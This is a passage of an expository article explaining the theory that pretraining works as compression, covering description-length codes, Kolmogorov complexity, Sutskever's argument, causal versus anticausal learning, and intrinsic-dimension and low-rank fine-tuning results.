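# Pretraining as compression: why pretrained models need less information to learn a new task, and what that does for robustness

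## Background: pretraining, fine-tuning and measuring information in bits

Self-supervised pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data, such as web text or photographs, by having it predict some parts of the data from other parts. Fine-tuning trains the same network further on a particular task, usually with far fewer examples, all of them labelled. Most language models and many vision models are pretrained and then fine-tuned. A pretrained network often needs only a very small change to do well at a new task, and one proposed explanation is that pretraining is a form of data compression. On this view, the network has already stored structure that the new task shares with the pretraining data, so it needs less additional information to learn the task. Testing this explanation requires a way to measure, in bits, the information in both data and networks.

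The prediction task varies with the data. In next-word prediction, the network is given "The capital of France is" and assigns a probability to every word that might follow. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that "Paris" gets more probability next time. In masked-word prediction, the gap can fall anywhere, as in "She ___ the letter and put it back in the envelope", and the network uses the words on both sides. For images, one method blanks out many squares of a photograph and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. Another, contrastive training, takes two crops of one photograph of a dog, mixes the second with crops of other photographs, and trains the network to pick out the one that matches the first. None of these tasks needs labels written by people, because the data already contain the answers.

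Fine-tuning does need labels. A company that wants to sort film reviews into positive and negative might take a network pretrained on web text and continue training it on 5,000 reviews that its staff have labelled. New film reviews from the same website are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the fine-tuning data. Reviews of kitchen appliances are out-of-distribution, and a good score on film reviews does not guarantee a good score on them. The difference can be subtler than a change of subject. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of showing a cow on a beach to a vision model that was trained on pictures of cows and pictures of beaches, but none with both.

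### Prediction as compression

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree on a code for sending a long string made up of the symbols a, b, c and d. If all four symbols are equally likely, the best they can do is two bits per symbol, using the codewords 00, 01, 10 and 11. If some symbols are more common than others, they can use short codewords for the common ones and longer ones for the rest.

| Symbol | Probability p | Codeword | Length, −log₂ p |
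|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1 bit |
| b | 1/4 | 10 | 2 bits |
| c | 1/8 | 110 | 3 bits |
| d | 1/8 | 111 | 3 bits |

No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can always tell where one ends. The average length is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits, and a message of 1,000 symbols shrinks from 2,000 bits to about 1,750. The saving depends on the probabilities being right. If the source instead produces d half the time, c a quarter of the time, and a and b an eighth of the time each, the same code averages 2.625 bits per symbol, more than the plain two-bit code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, gives the general result that the code matching the true probabilities has the shortest expected length, and a code matching any other probabilities has a longer one.

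In general, as in the last column of the table, an outcome to which the code assigns probability p takes −log₂ p bits. Real probabilities are rarely powers of one half, and arithmetic coding handles those that aren't by representing the whole message as one number between 0 and 1. The sender divides that interval in proportion to the symbols' probabilities, keeps the slice for the first symbol, divides that slice again for the second symbol, and so on. With the probabilities above, an initial a leaves the interval from 0 to 0.5, and a following b narrows it to 0.25 to 0.375. Identifying this slice, which has width 1/8, takes three bits, one for the a and two for the b. Rounding adds a bit or two to the entire message, however long it is.

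A language model fits into this scheme directly, because its output is a probability for each possible next word. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p over the words that actually came next. It therefore minimises the size of the file that an arithmetic coder would produce from the model's predictions, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, point out. A word to which the model gave probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a word to which it gave 1/1,000 costs about ten. (Training software usually reports the loss with natural logarithms; dividing by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits.)

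Delétang and colleagues measured how well this works on the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia archive. The standard program gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its size. Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, reduced it to 8.3%. A much smaller network, with 3.2 million weights and trained only on the first tenth of the same archive, reduced it to 17.0%. However, the small network expanded image data to 215.8% of its original size because, as in the four-symbol example, the code was based on the wrong probabilities.

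No code can shorten every message, because there are fewer short descriptions than messages. Grünwald calculates that a code fixed in advance can shorten fewer than one in a million strings by more than 20 bits. So when such a code shortens a message by a lot, the message has some regularity that the code exploits.

### Two-part and prequential codes

Chinchilla's 8.3% does not count the model itself, which the receiver needs to decode the file. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes. Including it brings the "compressed" Wikipedia text to 14,008% of its original size.

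The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts both. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, summarise it as the view that the shortest description of a dataset is the best explanation of it. Rissanen's original version was the two-part code. The sender first transmits a model H and then transmits the data D with the help of H, for a total of

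L(H) + L(D|H), where L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H).

In the four-symbol example, suppose that stating the probabilities takes 30 bits. For 1,000 symbols the total is 30 + 1,750 = 1,780 bits, still well under the 2,000 bits the plain code uses. For 100 symbols the total is 30 + 175 = 205 bits, slightly more than the plain code's 200. A more complex model reduces the total only when there are enough data that the bits it saves exceed the extra bits needed to describe it.

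The weak point is L(H), the length of the model. There is one sensible way to define the length of the data given the model, but Grünwald notes that the same model can be long under one code for models and short under another. This becomes a serious problem with neural networks. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) uses the example of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. Alice and Bob both have the images, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels, which only she has. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so all the labels take about 166,000 bits. If Alice uses a network with a million weights at 32 bits each, sending the weights alone takes 32 million bits.

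The prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") avoids this problem by never sending the weights. It goes back to work by Rissanen and by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on the network's architecture, starting weights, training procedure and random seed, so that training on the same data gives them identical networks.

1. Alice encodes the first label with the probabilities that the untrained network assigns, and sends it.
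2. Bob, who has an identical network, decodes the label.
3. Both of them train on that image and label, and again have identical networks.
4. Alice encodes the second label with the updated network, and they carry on in this way to the last label.

If pᵢ stands for the network's predictions after training on the first i labels, the total cost is

−log₂ p₀(y₁|x₁) − log₂ p₁(y₂|x₂) − … − log₂ pₙ₋₁(yₙ|xₙ).

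At the end Bob has all the labels. He also has Alice's trained network, though she never sent him a weight.

The method does not depend on neural networks. For the four symbols, Alice and Bob could start each symbol with a count of one, predict in proportion to the counts, and add one to a symbol's count whenever it appears. For the message a, a, b, a, the predicted probabilities are 1/4, 2/5, 1/6 and 3/7, and the costs are 2, 1.3, 2.6 and 1.2 bits. That comes to 7.1 bits against 8 for the fixed code, with no table of probabilities to send. (The counts have to start above zero. Otherwise a new symbol would have probability zero and an infinite cost.)

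Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the CIFAR-10 labels. They sent the labels in blocks and retrained the network only between blocks, because retraining after every label would have taken too long.

| Code | Bits for the 50,000 labels | Relative to no model |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 166,000 | 1 |
| Two-part, 32 bits per weight | over 428 million | over 2,500 |
| Two-part, compressed weights | over 14 million | over 83 |
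| Variational (weights at limited precision) | 89,000 | 0.54 |
| Prequential | 45,300 | 0.27 |

The networks behind both two-part rows and the prequential row all classified about 93% of the test images correctly. Yet the two-part code is far too long to be a useful description of the labels, while the prequential code needs almost three quarters fewer bits than sending the labels directly. Classical theory predicts no such gap. For a well-behaved statistical model with d parameters and n data points, both codes should add roughly (d/2) log₂ n bits, which is nearly 8 million bits for a million weights and 50,000 labels. Deep networks do not meet the assumptions behind that formula. The number of weights has no direct effect on the length of the prequential code, which depends on how quickly the predictions improve as labels come in.

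The prequential total also distinguishes learning from memorising. A large network can fit random labels perfectly, but Blier and Ollivier prove that practically no code can send them in appreciably fewer bits than it takes without a model. Earlier random labels don't help predict later ones, so training on them doesn't lower the prequential total.

The code also has drawbacks. Its total length depends on the training procedure and the order of the examples, and it includes the extra bits added by bad early predictions. The best CIFAR-10 network in the comparison needed about 1,000 labels before its predictions beat uniform guessing, and about 5,000 before its running total fell below that of uniform guessing.

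It is also unclear how many of the 45,300 bits describe the network rather than the labels. Blier and Ollivier suggested subtracting the number of bits needed to encode the same labels with the final trained network, and treating the remainder as the information that the weights have gained from the data. On a plot of the loss during training, this is the area between the curve and its final level. For some years the subtraction was only a heuristic, since all the bits that Alice sends encode labels rather than weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved a version of it for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly. On average, the remainder is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, provided the code for weights matches the distribution of weights that training produces.

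### Kolmogorov complexity

Each of these codes works within a family of models that someone has chosen, whereas Kolmogorov complexity allows any computer program as a description. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand 1s in a row, which a one-line loop can print. The first million binary digits of π also have a short program, although they look random. The shortest program for a record of a million coin tosses is almost certainly about as long as the record itself.

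The conditional complexity K(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that prints y when given x as input, not counting the length of x. Let x be a long novel and y the same novel in capital letters. K(y) is large, because a program without input has to contain the text in some compressed form. K(y|x) is small, because the program only has to convert letters to capitals. If x is instead a table of rainfall figures, K(y|x) is about as large as K(y).

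No program can compute these quantities in general. Suppose one could compute K for every string. Then a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. This second program needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits. If the instructions take 1,000 bits, a program of about 1,040 bits prints a string whose shortest program is supposed to be at least a million bits long, which is a contradiction. If the instructions are longer, replacing a million with a large enough number gives the same contradiction. Conditional complexity is uncomputable too, because it equals K(y) when x is empty.

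K also depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. A Lisp system can run any Java program using a translator written in Lisp, so the shortest Lisp program for a string exceeds the shortest Java program by at most the translator's length, which is the same for every string. The same argument works in the other direction, and for K(y|x). This constant hardly matters for a string of billions of bits, but it can matter a great deal for a description of a few hundred bits. *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) warns that the theorem puts no limit on the constant's size in practice.

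Upper bounds, however, are easy to get. If a description reproduces the data, the shortest description can be no longer than that one, up to the fixed length of the decoder. All the codes in the CIFAR-10 table give upper bounds on the same quantity, the complexity of the labels given the images, and the largest is more than nine thousand times the smallest. Useful lower bounds for a particular string usually can't be proved. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's implies a limit for every formal system, often no more than a few thousand bits, and the system cannot prove that any specific string's complexity is above that limit. Every measured figure is therefore an upper bound under a chosen code, and a better code may lower it.

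This also applies when the receiver has something to start from. The conditional description length of a set of labels, or of a fine-tuned network, is the number of bits the sender still has to supply when the receiver already has something else, such as a pretrained model. The prequential protocol needs only one change to measure it: Alice and Bob start from identical copies of the pretrained network instead of from random weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) set up fine-tuning this way in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. If the measured length is 5,000 bits with the pretrained model and 45,000 without it, the gap of 40,000 is an estimate of the saving, not an upper or lower bound, because each figure may exceed its true minimum by an unknown amount.

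## The argument that compressing unlabelled data makes later tasks cheaper

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the compression argument in a 2023 talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, *An Observation on Generalization*. He began with the statistical guarantee for training with labels. If a network makes few errors on its training examples, and the examples outnumber its degrees of freedom, it will also make few errors on new examples from the same source. Pretraining without labels has no comparable guarantee, because it minimises one quantity, such as the error in predicting the next word, and people then use the network for something else, such as sorting film reviews. Pretraining on uniformly random data cannot help at all, since the data contain no pattern to learn.

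Unlabelled data clearly must help in one special case, breaking a substitution cipher. Such a cipher replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. Someone with a long enciphered text and some ordinary English, but no matching pairs, can look for the replacement that gives the enciphered text the letter patterns of English. If the text is long enough, only one replacement will do this. Most pretraining is less clear-cut, and Sutskever used compression to give a general account.

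### Joint compression and the chain rule

Let X be a file of unlabelled data and Y a file of data for the later task. A good compressor produces a shorter total output when it compresses the two files together than when it compresses them separately, because it can use patterns from X when it encodes Y. If X is an encyclopedia and Y a set of film reviews, it has to describe English spelling and grammar only once. The difference in total length measures the structure that the files share.

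The ideal is the conditional complexity K(Y|X). Another method of compressing Y with the help of X can beat it by no more than the length of that method's own code. Sutskever describes this as low regret, because anyone who reached K(Y|X) would know that nobody else could have got much more help from X. This holds even when X is useless, in which case K(Y|X) is about the same as K(Y).

*A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*, a blog post that reconstructs the talk, points out that when the task is to predict labels, Y stands for the labels given their inputs. Only the labels then take bits to encode, as in the CIFAR-10 comparison.

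Nobody feeds a network a trillion words of side information each time it has to predict a label, so K(Y|X) looks like an awkward target. The chain rule of Kolmogorov complexity offers a way round this:

K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X), up to a term of order log K(X,Y).

One direction is easy to prove. A program that prints X, followed by a program that prints Y from X, prints both, and the logarithmic term covers the bits that mark where the first program ends. The other direction needs a counting argument, which goes back to Zvonkin and Levin in 1970. Suppose the shortest program for the pair has m bits. Given X, a program can list every string whose pair with X has complexity at most m, and pick out Y by its position. If the list has N entries, the position takes log₂ N bits. But there are fewer than 2^(m+1) such pairs across all X, so fewer than 2^(m+1)/N strings can have a list that long. A program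 can therefore identify X by its position among those strings, in about m − log₂ N bits. The two positions together take about m bits, so describing X first and then Y takes almost no more bits than describing the pair directly.

The shortest joint description therefore already makes the best use of X for Y. Joint compression is also easy to express as training on the pooled data to minimise the total prediction loss, which is the total code length. Pretraining on X and then fine-tuning on Y is a cruder version that works on the two terms of the chain rule one after the other. In a note from December 2025, *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* calls the detour through K(Y|X) backwards, because an observer with both datasets should look for the shortest program that prints both. That is fair in theory, but K(Y|X) is the part of the total code length left to minimise when a company fine-tunes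 a model that somebody else has pretrained.

The same post gives the example of a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs and adapted to CIFAR-10. A program that receives the photographs can reproduce the labels if it contains the training code, the weights of a small final layer, and corrections for the labels that the network gets wrong. The millions of pretrained weights don't add to the program's length, because the program regenerates them by rerunning the pretraining on the photographs.

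### An example with a shared module

Suppose Y needs a module of 10,000 bits, such as a set of rules for working out the grammar of a sentence, plus 200 bits that specify which grammatical feature decides the label. Without any help, the program for Y is 10,200 bits long. Now let X be a million-bit file that contains the module and is already compressed as far as possible. The program for Y can copy the module from X, using about 20 bits to specify where it starts, so it needs only about 220 bits in total. The shortest description of X and Y together is about 1,000,220 bits, compared with 1,010,200 bits for separate descriptions, because the joint description includes the module only once.

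If X is instead a million bits of compressed weather records, which have nothing in common with the module, Y still takes 10,200 bits to encode, even if a network compresses the weather records perfectly.

A third possibility is that X contains the module in encrypted form, under a 128-bit key that appears nowhere in the data. If the decryption routine is part of the programming language, the shortest program needs the key, the position and the 200 bits, about 350 bits in all. In theory, this is nearly as good as having the module unencrypted. But without the key, the encrypted module looks like random bits to any practical learner, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. At a billion billion keys per second, trying them all would take around ten trillion years.

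| What X contains | K(Y\|X) | Cost for a practical learner |
|---|---|---|
| The module | about 220 bits | about 220 bits, if it finds the module |
| Nothing relevant | 10,200 bits | 10,200 bits |
| The module, encrypted | about 350 bits | 10,200 bits |

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it doesn't capture the difference between the first and last rows. To address this gap, Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity, which counts only the structure that a learner with limited computation can extract. Even in the first row, the learner has to search for the right program. *Zeta Distribution and Transfer Learning Problem* (2018) gives an upper bound on the time a general program search needs for a new task, and that bound doubles with each bit of conditional complexity. Blind search over 220-bit programs is as infeasible as trying the keys, so the learner must have a better way to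 find the right one.

For the argument to apply to real networks, then, four things have to be true:

1. X and Y share structure.
2. Training on X finds that structure.
3. Fine-tuning can reach the structure and reuse it.
4. A shorter remainder is a better solution to Y.

### Whether the data share structure

Well before Sutskever's talk, researchers had proposed conditional complexity as a measure of how related two tasks are. Mahmud and Ray (2007), in *Transfer Learning using Kolmogorov Complexity*, represent the solution to each task as a program and define the relatedness of an old solution h′ to a new one h by K(h|h′). Their ideal learner gives each candidate h an initial weight of 2 to the power −K(h|h′), so candidates that a short program can build from the old solution start with more weight. If h is the true source of the labels, the learner's total expected squared error is at most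 K(h|h′) × ln 2, however many examples it sees. With the figures from the example, the bound drops from about 7,070 to about 150. Mahmud (2007), in *On Universal Transfer Learning*, extends this to universal measures of relatedness between tasks.

Mahmud and Ray conclude that transfer from earlier tasks is "always justified", however unrelated they look, because a program can ignore its input, so K(h|h′) is never more than a constant above K(h). *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes the same observation about access to a pretrained model, which can only reduce the length of the shortest program for a task. Transfer therefore doesn't harm an ideal learner, though it may not help either. It could still harm a network, because a network can't ignore its starting weights.

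Mahmud and Ray also tried a practical approximation with decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. They learned trees on one database, then used them as prior knowledge when training on only 20% of the examples in a second database. All 12 transfers between databases reduced the error, by between 19% and 72%. For instance, trees learned from German credit records reduced the error in classifying mushrooms from 13.8% to 3.9%.

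Credit records probably contain little information about mushrooms. The approximation compared two trees by counting the nodes they had in the same positions, whatever test each node applied, so only the size and shape of the trees carried over. Consistent with this, the error on Australian credit records fell from 23.2% to between 15.2% and 15.5% whether the earlier trees came from German credit, bacterial proteins or hepatitis patients. Size and shape are a very general kind of shared structure, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where X contains a specific module that Y needs.

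A more serious objection is that unlabelled inputs may carry no information about labels. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that this depends on whether the inputs cause the labels or the labels cause the inputs. In one of its examples, the task is to predict how a cell will splice genetic material from its genomic sequence, so the input is a cause and the label is its effect. If the splicing mechanism works the same way on any sequence, then even a large collection of sequences carries no information about the mechanism. *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) states this assumption in algorithmic terms: the distribution of the causes and the rule from causes to effects share no information. K(Y|X) is then no smaller than K(Y), as with the weather records.

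With handwritten digits, the label is the cause and the input is the effect, because a person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the image. Images of 7s tend to resemble each other more than they resemble images of 4s, so a model can find these groups from unlabelled images. A few labels are then enough to match each group to its digit.

Schölkopf and colleagues checked the prediction against other groups' published results on semi-supervised learning, which trains on labelled and unlabelled examples of the same task. Among datasets for predicting numerical quantities, they judged seven to be anticausal (the target causes some of the inputs) and nine to be causal. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156) and usually made little difference on the causal ones (p = 0.6523). The first p-value is the lowest their test can give with seven datasets,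 but seven is a small sample. The evidence on classification is thinner, since only three of 26 datasets in the larger comparison counted as causal, and the researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) notes similar results for language processing.

The objection probably matters less for large-scale pretraining than for the methods in those comparisons. Predicting sentiment is an anticausal task, because the writer's opinion of a film causes the words of the review, and many other things people want to infer from a text or a photograph are also among its causes. Web text also contains much more than inputs, since it includes papers about splicing as well as sequences. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) cites earlier results on a related exception, where unlabelled causes help if the learner also has data on further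 consequences of the effect, such as the proteins that a cell makes after splicing. The splicing example is itself open to argument, because evolution has shaped genomes to work with the splicing machinery. The objection is strongest where the pretraining data contain only inputs, and those inputs cause the labels through a mechanism that had no part in producing the inputs.

### Whether training finds the structure

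No algorithm can compute K(Y|X), so no training method can be guaranteed to reach it. The usual reply is that K(Y|X) is a target, and a network's compression can improve even if nobody can measure how far it is from that target. This is true, but it gives no reason to think that networks get close.

Sutskever argues that a neural network is a circuit and a circuit is a small computer, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, is a search through programs. It searches only programs that fit within a certain amount of memory and a certain number of steps. Larger networks allow for more programs, which may be why they do better. He offered iGPT, an OpenAI experiment from 2020, as evidence from outside language. The researchers turned images into sequences of pixels and trained networks to predict the next pixel. The better a network predicted pixels, the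 better a simple linear classifier could recognise objects from the network's internal representation, and the method reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10. We would expect this if compressing the unlabelled data better left less to learn for the later task. But the result is a correlation across networks that also differed in size, and it concerns one family of tasks.

Two papers from 2025 try to connect Kolmogorov complexity more formally to the transformer, the network design behind most large language models. Wan (2025), in *Unifying Two Types of Scaling Laws*, treats pretraining as a prequential code for the training text and argues that the code's length approximates an upper bound on the joint complexity of the text and the model. Wan also proves that, in theory, a series of transformers exists whose outputs converge on the conditional complexity of a text given an ideal model. The proof,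 which has little to do with training, uses a procedure that runs every program up to a certain length for t steps, keeps the shortest one that prints the text, and repeats this with larger and larger t. A transformer could carry out this procedure if it had infinitely precise numbers and its attention selected single positions instead of blending many. Wan says there is no proof that actual trained models converge in this way, or that the ideal model exists.

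The same paper gives a natural counterpart to the encrypted module. The task is to decide, for each of many sets of whole numbers, whether some of its members add up to 42. A very short program can produce all the answers by trying every combination, so the answers have low complexity given the sets. But a transformer's running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input, and if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no method that fast can get every case right. The transformer will then be unable to predict some of the answers, despite their low complexity. More computation reduces the problem, and Wan suggests that larger models and longer written-out reasoning help because both add steps.

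In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) prove that there is a training objective that would reward a transformer encoder, which reads a whole input and classifies it, for finding any regularity at all. They set the network's weights so that it acts as an interpreter for a general-purpose computer, and they store the program to run in extra tokens at the start of the input. If the description length of such a network counts only the length of its program, then as the network's size grows without limit, the shortest two-part description of any set of labels is at most a constant longer than under any other two-part code.

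An objective's minimum is useful only if training can find it. Shaw and colleagues tested a trainable version of their objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. They then tested the networks on strings of lengths that were not in the training data.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on new lengths |
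|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction loss only | – | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution, which is about 3,000 times shorter and the only one that works on new lengths, scores clearly better on the objective. Gradient descent from random weights never got near it. A simpler experiment failed in a similar way, partly because the code for weights settled early into a single cluster of values when the short solution needed several. A good objective and a large enough network are therefore not sufficient for training to find even an 870-bit solution, and whether it finds a particular piece of structure has to be tested by experiment. All these networks started from scratch, so the result does not show that pretraining fails to find structure in web text.

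### Whether fine-tuning can reach it

The shortest program for X and Y is about as long as the one for Y and X, so the order of the data makes almost no difference to Kolmogorov complexity. Order makes a large difference to networks, as Sutskever acknowledged after the talk. He attributed this to gradient descent being a weak search procedure, in which features learned early tend to persist, and said that the analogy with Kolmogorov complexity does not apply everywhere. This matters for fine-tuning because the chain rule justifies compressing X and Y together, whereas fine-tuning starts from weights already trained on X.

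Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, define the distance from one task to another as the number of bits needed to turn a best model of the first into a best model of the second, taking the worst case over the best models of the first task. This distance is not symmetric. When they estimated a version of it for neural networks, going from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of small colour images, to handwritten digits was easier than the reverse, because a model of the harder task contains more that can be reused.

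But the distance is only a lower bound on how hard fine-tuning is. Gradient descent moves in small steps, each of which has to improve on the last, and there may be no such route to a solution that is only a few bits away. *Dynamics and Reachability of Learning Tasks* (2018) introduced the term reachability for this. The standard example is a set of images and a slightly blurred copy. The two tasks are very close by any reasonable measure, yet Achille and colleagues cite experiments in which networks first trained on the blurred images could not be fine-tuned to solve the task with the sharp ones. They attribute this to the early training, which leads the network to a solution that is locally good but far from the best ones for sharp images. They conjecture that training reaches a task when a continuous path of optimal solutions, from simple models to complex ones, leads to it.

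So pretraining can find shared structure and still store it in a form that fine-tuning can't use. Sutskever raised a milder version of this problem about iGPT. Compression explains why a network's representation should contain information about the objects in a picture, but not why a linear classifier should be able to extract it. He had no firm explanation for that, though he thought there must be a deep one.

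### Whether a shorter remainder is a better solution

A small change to a pretrained network leaves little room to memorise the labels of a new task. Suppose 5,000 film reviews are split evenly between two labels. Memorising the labels takes about 5,000 bits, so a 200-bit change to a network that did not already have them can memorise only about 200. If the changed network still gets all 5,000 right, it must have found a pattern. The blog post *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning* therefore predicts that fine-tuned models will do well on new examples if they need only a small change from the pretrained model. Formal bounds on accuracy similarly connect small changes to good performance on new examples.

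A short program that reproduces a dataset's labels is not always a usable classifier. Achille and colleagues point out that if a dataset happens to list all its negative examples before its positive ones, two numbers are enough to reproduce every label. The conditional complexity of the labels, K(Y|X), is then tiny however hard the task is, but the program is useless for the next example. Shuffling the data does not entirely fix this. They construct a dataset in which one input contains the code of the correct classifier, so a short program can copy that code and label the rest, in any order. They therefore require a rule that sees one input at a time, and count the length of that rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors. Fine-tuned classifiers normally work this way, so K(Y|X) can be much smaller than the number of bits needed to describe a usable classifier and correct its errors.

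A short rule that fits all the fine-tuning labels may still be wrong. Suppose the fine-tuning photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand. A pretrained network may already distinguish grass from sand and cows from camels, and either distinction fits every label. If a rule based on the background takes another 50 bits to specify and one based on the animal takes another 200, the background rule is shorter, but it fails on a cow on a beach.

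## Measuring the cost in parameters: how small a change is enough

If a pretrained network already holds most of what a task needs, a small change should be enough to adapt it. One way to measure the change is to count the parameters training has to set. Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight, but most of that freedom may be unnecessary.

### Intrinsic dimension

In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed a test of how much freedom training needs. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to pretrained language models. It has four steps:

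1. Freeze the D pretrained weights, θ₀.
2. Choose a small number d and a random map P that turns any d numbers into a change to all D weights. The map stays fixed from then on.
3. Train only the d numbers, z, so that the network's weights are θ₀ + P(z). Training starts with z at zero, which gives exactly the pretrained network.
4. Repeat this for different values of d, and find the smallest one that reaches 90% of the score of full fine-tuning.

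That value is the task's intrinsic dimension for the network. If full fine-tuning reaches 85% accuracy, for example, the target is 76.5%.

With d = 1, training can move all the weights, but only along a single line in a random direction. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple case in which this is enough. Suppose a model has a thousand weights and solves its task whenever they add up to 1. Moving along a random line changes the sum at a steady rate, so at some point the sum is 1, unless the entries of the direction add up to exactly zero. One trained number is therefore enough. A task that imposes ten independent conditions of this sort takes ten trained numbers, however many weights the model has.

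Neural networks are not this simple, but studies of their loss commonly find that it rises steeply in a few directions and hardly changes in a great many others. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues, 2026) explains that a random subspace then needs only enough freedom to get the steep directions right.

Aghajanyan and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of two tasks for BERT and RoBERTa, language models pretrained to predict masked words. The first task, MRPC, involves classifying whether two sentences mean the same thing, and has about 3,700 training examples. The second, QQP, is a similar task with pairs of questions, and has about 363,000.

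| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

207 is a tiny fraction of RoBERTa-Large's weights, which number about 355 million. These figures come from a version of the method that uses some of the d numbers to scale the change in each layer. The plain version gives 322 for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. The figures are upper bounds because a random subspace is unlikely to be the best one, and Aghajanyan and colleagues think the true values are probably much lower.

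The 90% target is less demanding than it sounds because it is a share of the final score, not of the improvement. If two thirds of the examples have the same label, a model that always gives that label scores about 67%. With a final score of 85%, the target is 76.5%, which is only a little over half of the way from 67% to 85%. Some tolerance is still unavoidable. Araya and colleagues prove that the intrinsic dimension equals the full number of weights, however easy the task, if a random subspace has to contain an exact solution with certainty and all the solutions lie within a bounded region.

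### How pretraining changes the intrinsic dimension

A low intrinsic dimension, d, is not by itself evidence that pretraining is compression. *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) reports that Li and colleagues trained their networks from random starting weights, and d could still usually be orders of magnitude smaller than the number of weights. The better test is whether d falls as pretraining continues.

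Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch for 200,000 steps. Every 10,000 steps they measured the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks, searching values from 100 to 4 million. The intrinsic dimension fell throughout pretraining, although pretraining used no data from any of the tasks. Easier tasks, such as judging whether a Yelp review is positive, had a lower intrinsic dimension at every stage than ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another.

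The relative threshold makes this result stronger. Each target was 90% of what the same checkpoint could reach with full fine-tuning, and checkpoints with a lower intrinsic dimension tended to reach higher accuracy. So later checkpoints needed fewer trained parameters to meet a higher target. But no comparison model was pretrained on data unrelated to the tasks, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall in intrinsic dimension comes from stored structure and how much from pretraining making the network easier to train in general.

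Larger models also tend to need fewer trained numbers. Aghajanyan and colleagues found this trend on MRPC across more than a dozen existing models, but those models differed in their pretraining as well as their size. There are also exceptions, such as BERT-Large, which needs 2,493 numbers on MRPC with the plain version of the method, while BERT-Base needs only 1,861. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it compares models of different sizes within one family, Qwen2.5-Instruct. The larger models in that family needed fewer trained numbers to reach 95% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

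### TinyLoRA and the 13-parameter result

The usual way to fine-tune a large language model with fewer parameters is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B:

W′ = W + AB

If W has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million weights. At rank 1, the lowest setting, A is a single column and B a single row, so LoRA trains only 8,000 numbers for that matrix. Across the whole of Llama 3 8B, Meta's 8-billion-weight model, this still adds up to about 3 million numbers.

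Morris and colleagues designed TinyLoRA to go much lower. Its update is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits W into separate directions and ranks them by how strongly W acts on them. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest few directions (two in the main experiments). Each Pᵢ is then a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix, and training sets only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ. Many weight matrices can share the same v, so the total number of trained parameters can be as low as one. This is the intrinsic-dimension method with a different fixed map, which can only recombine the directions that each weight matrix already acts on most strongly.

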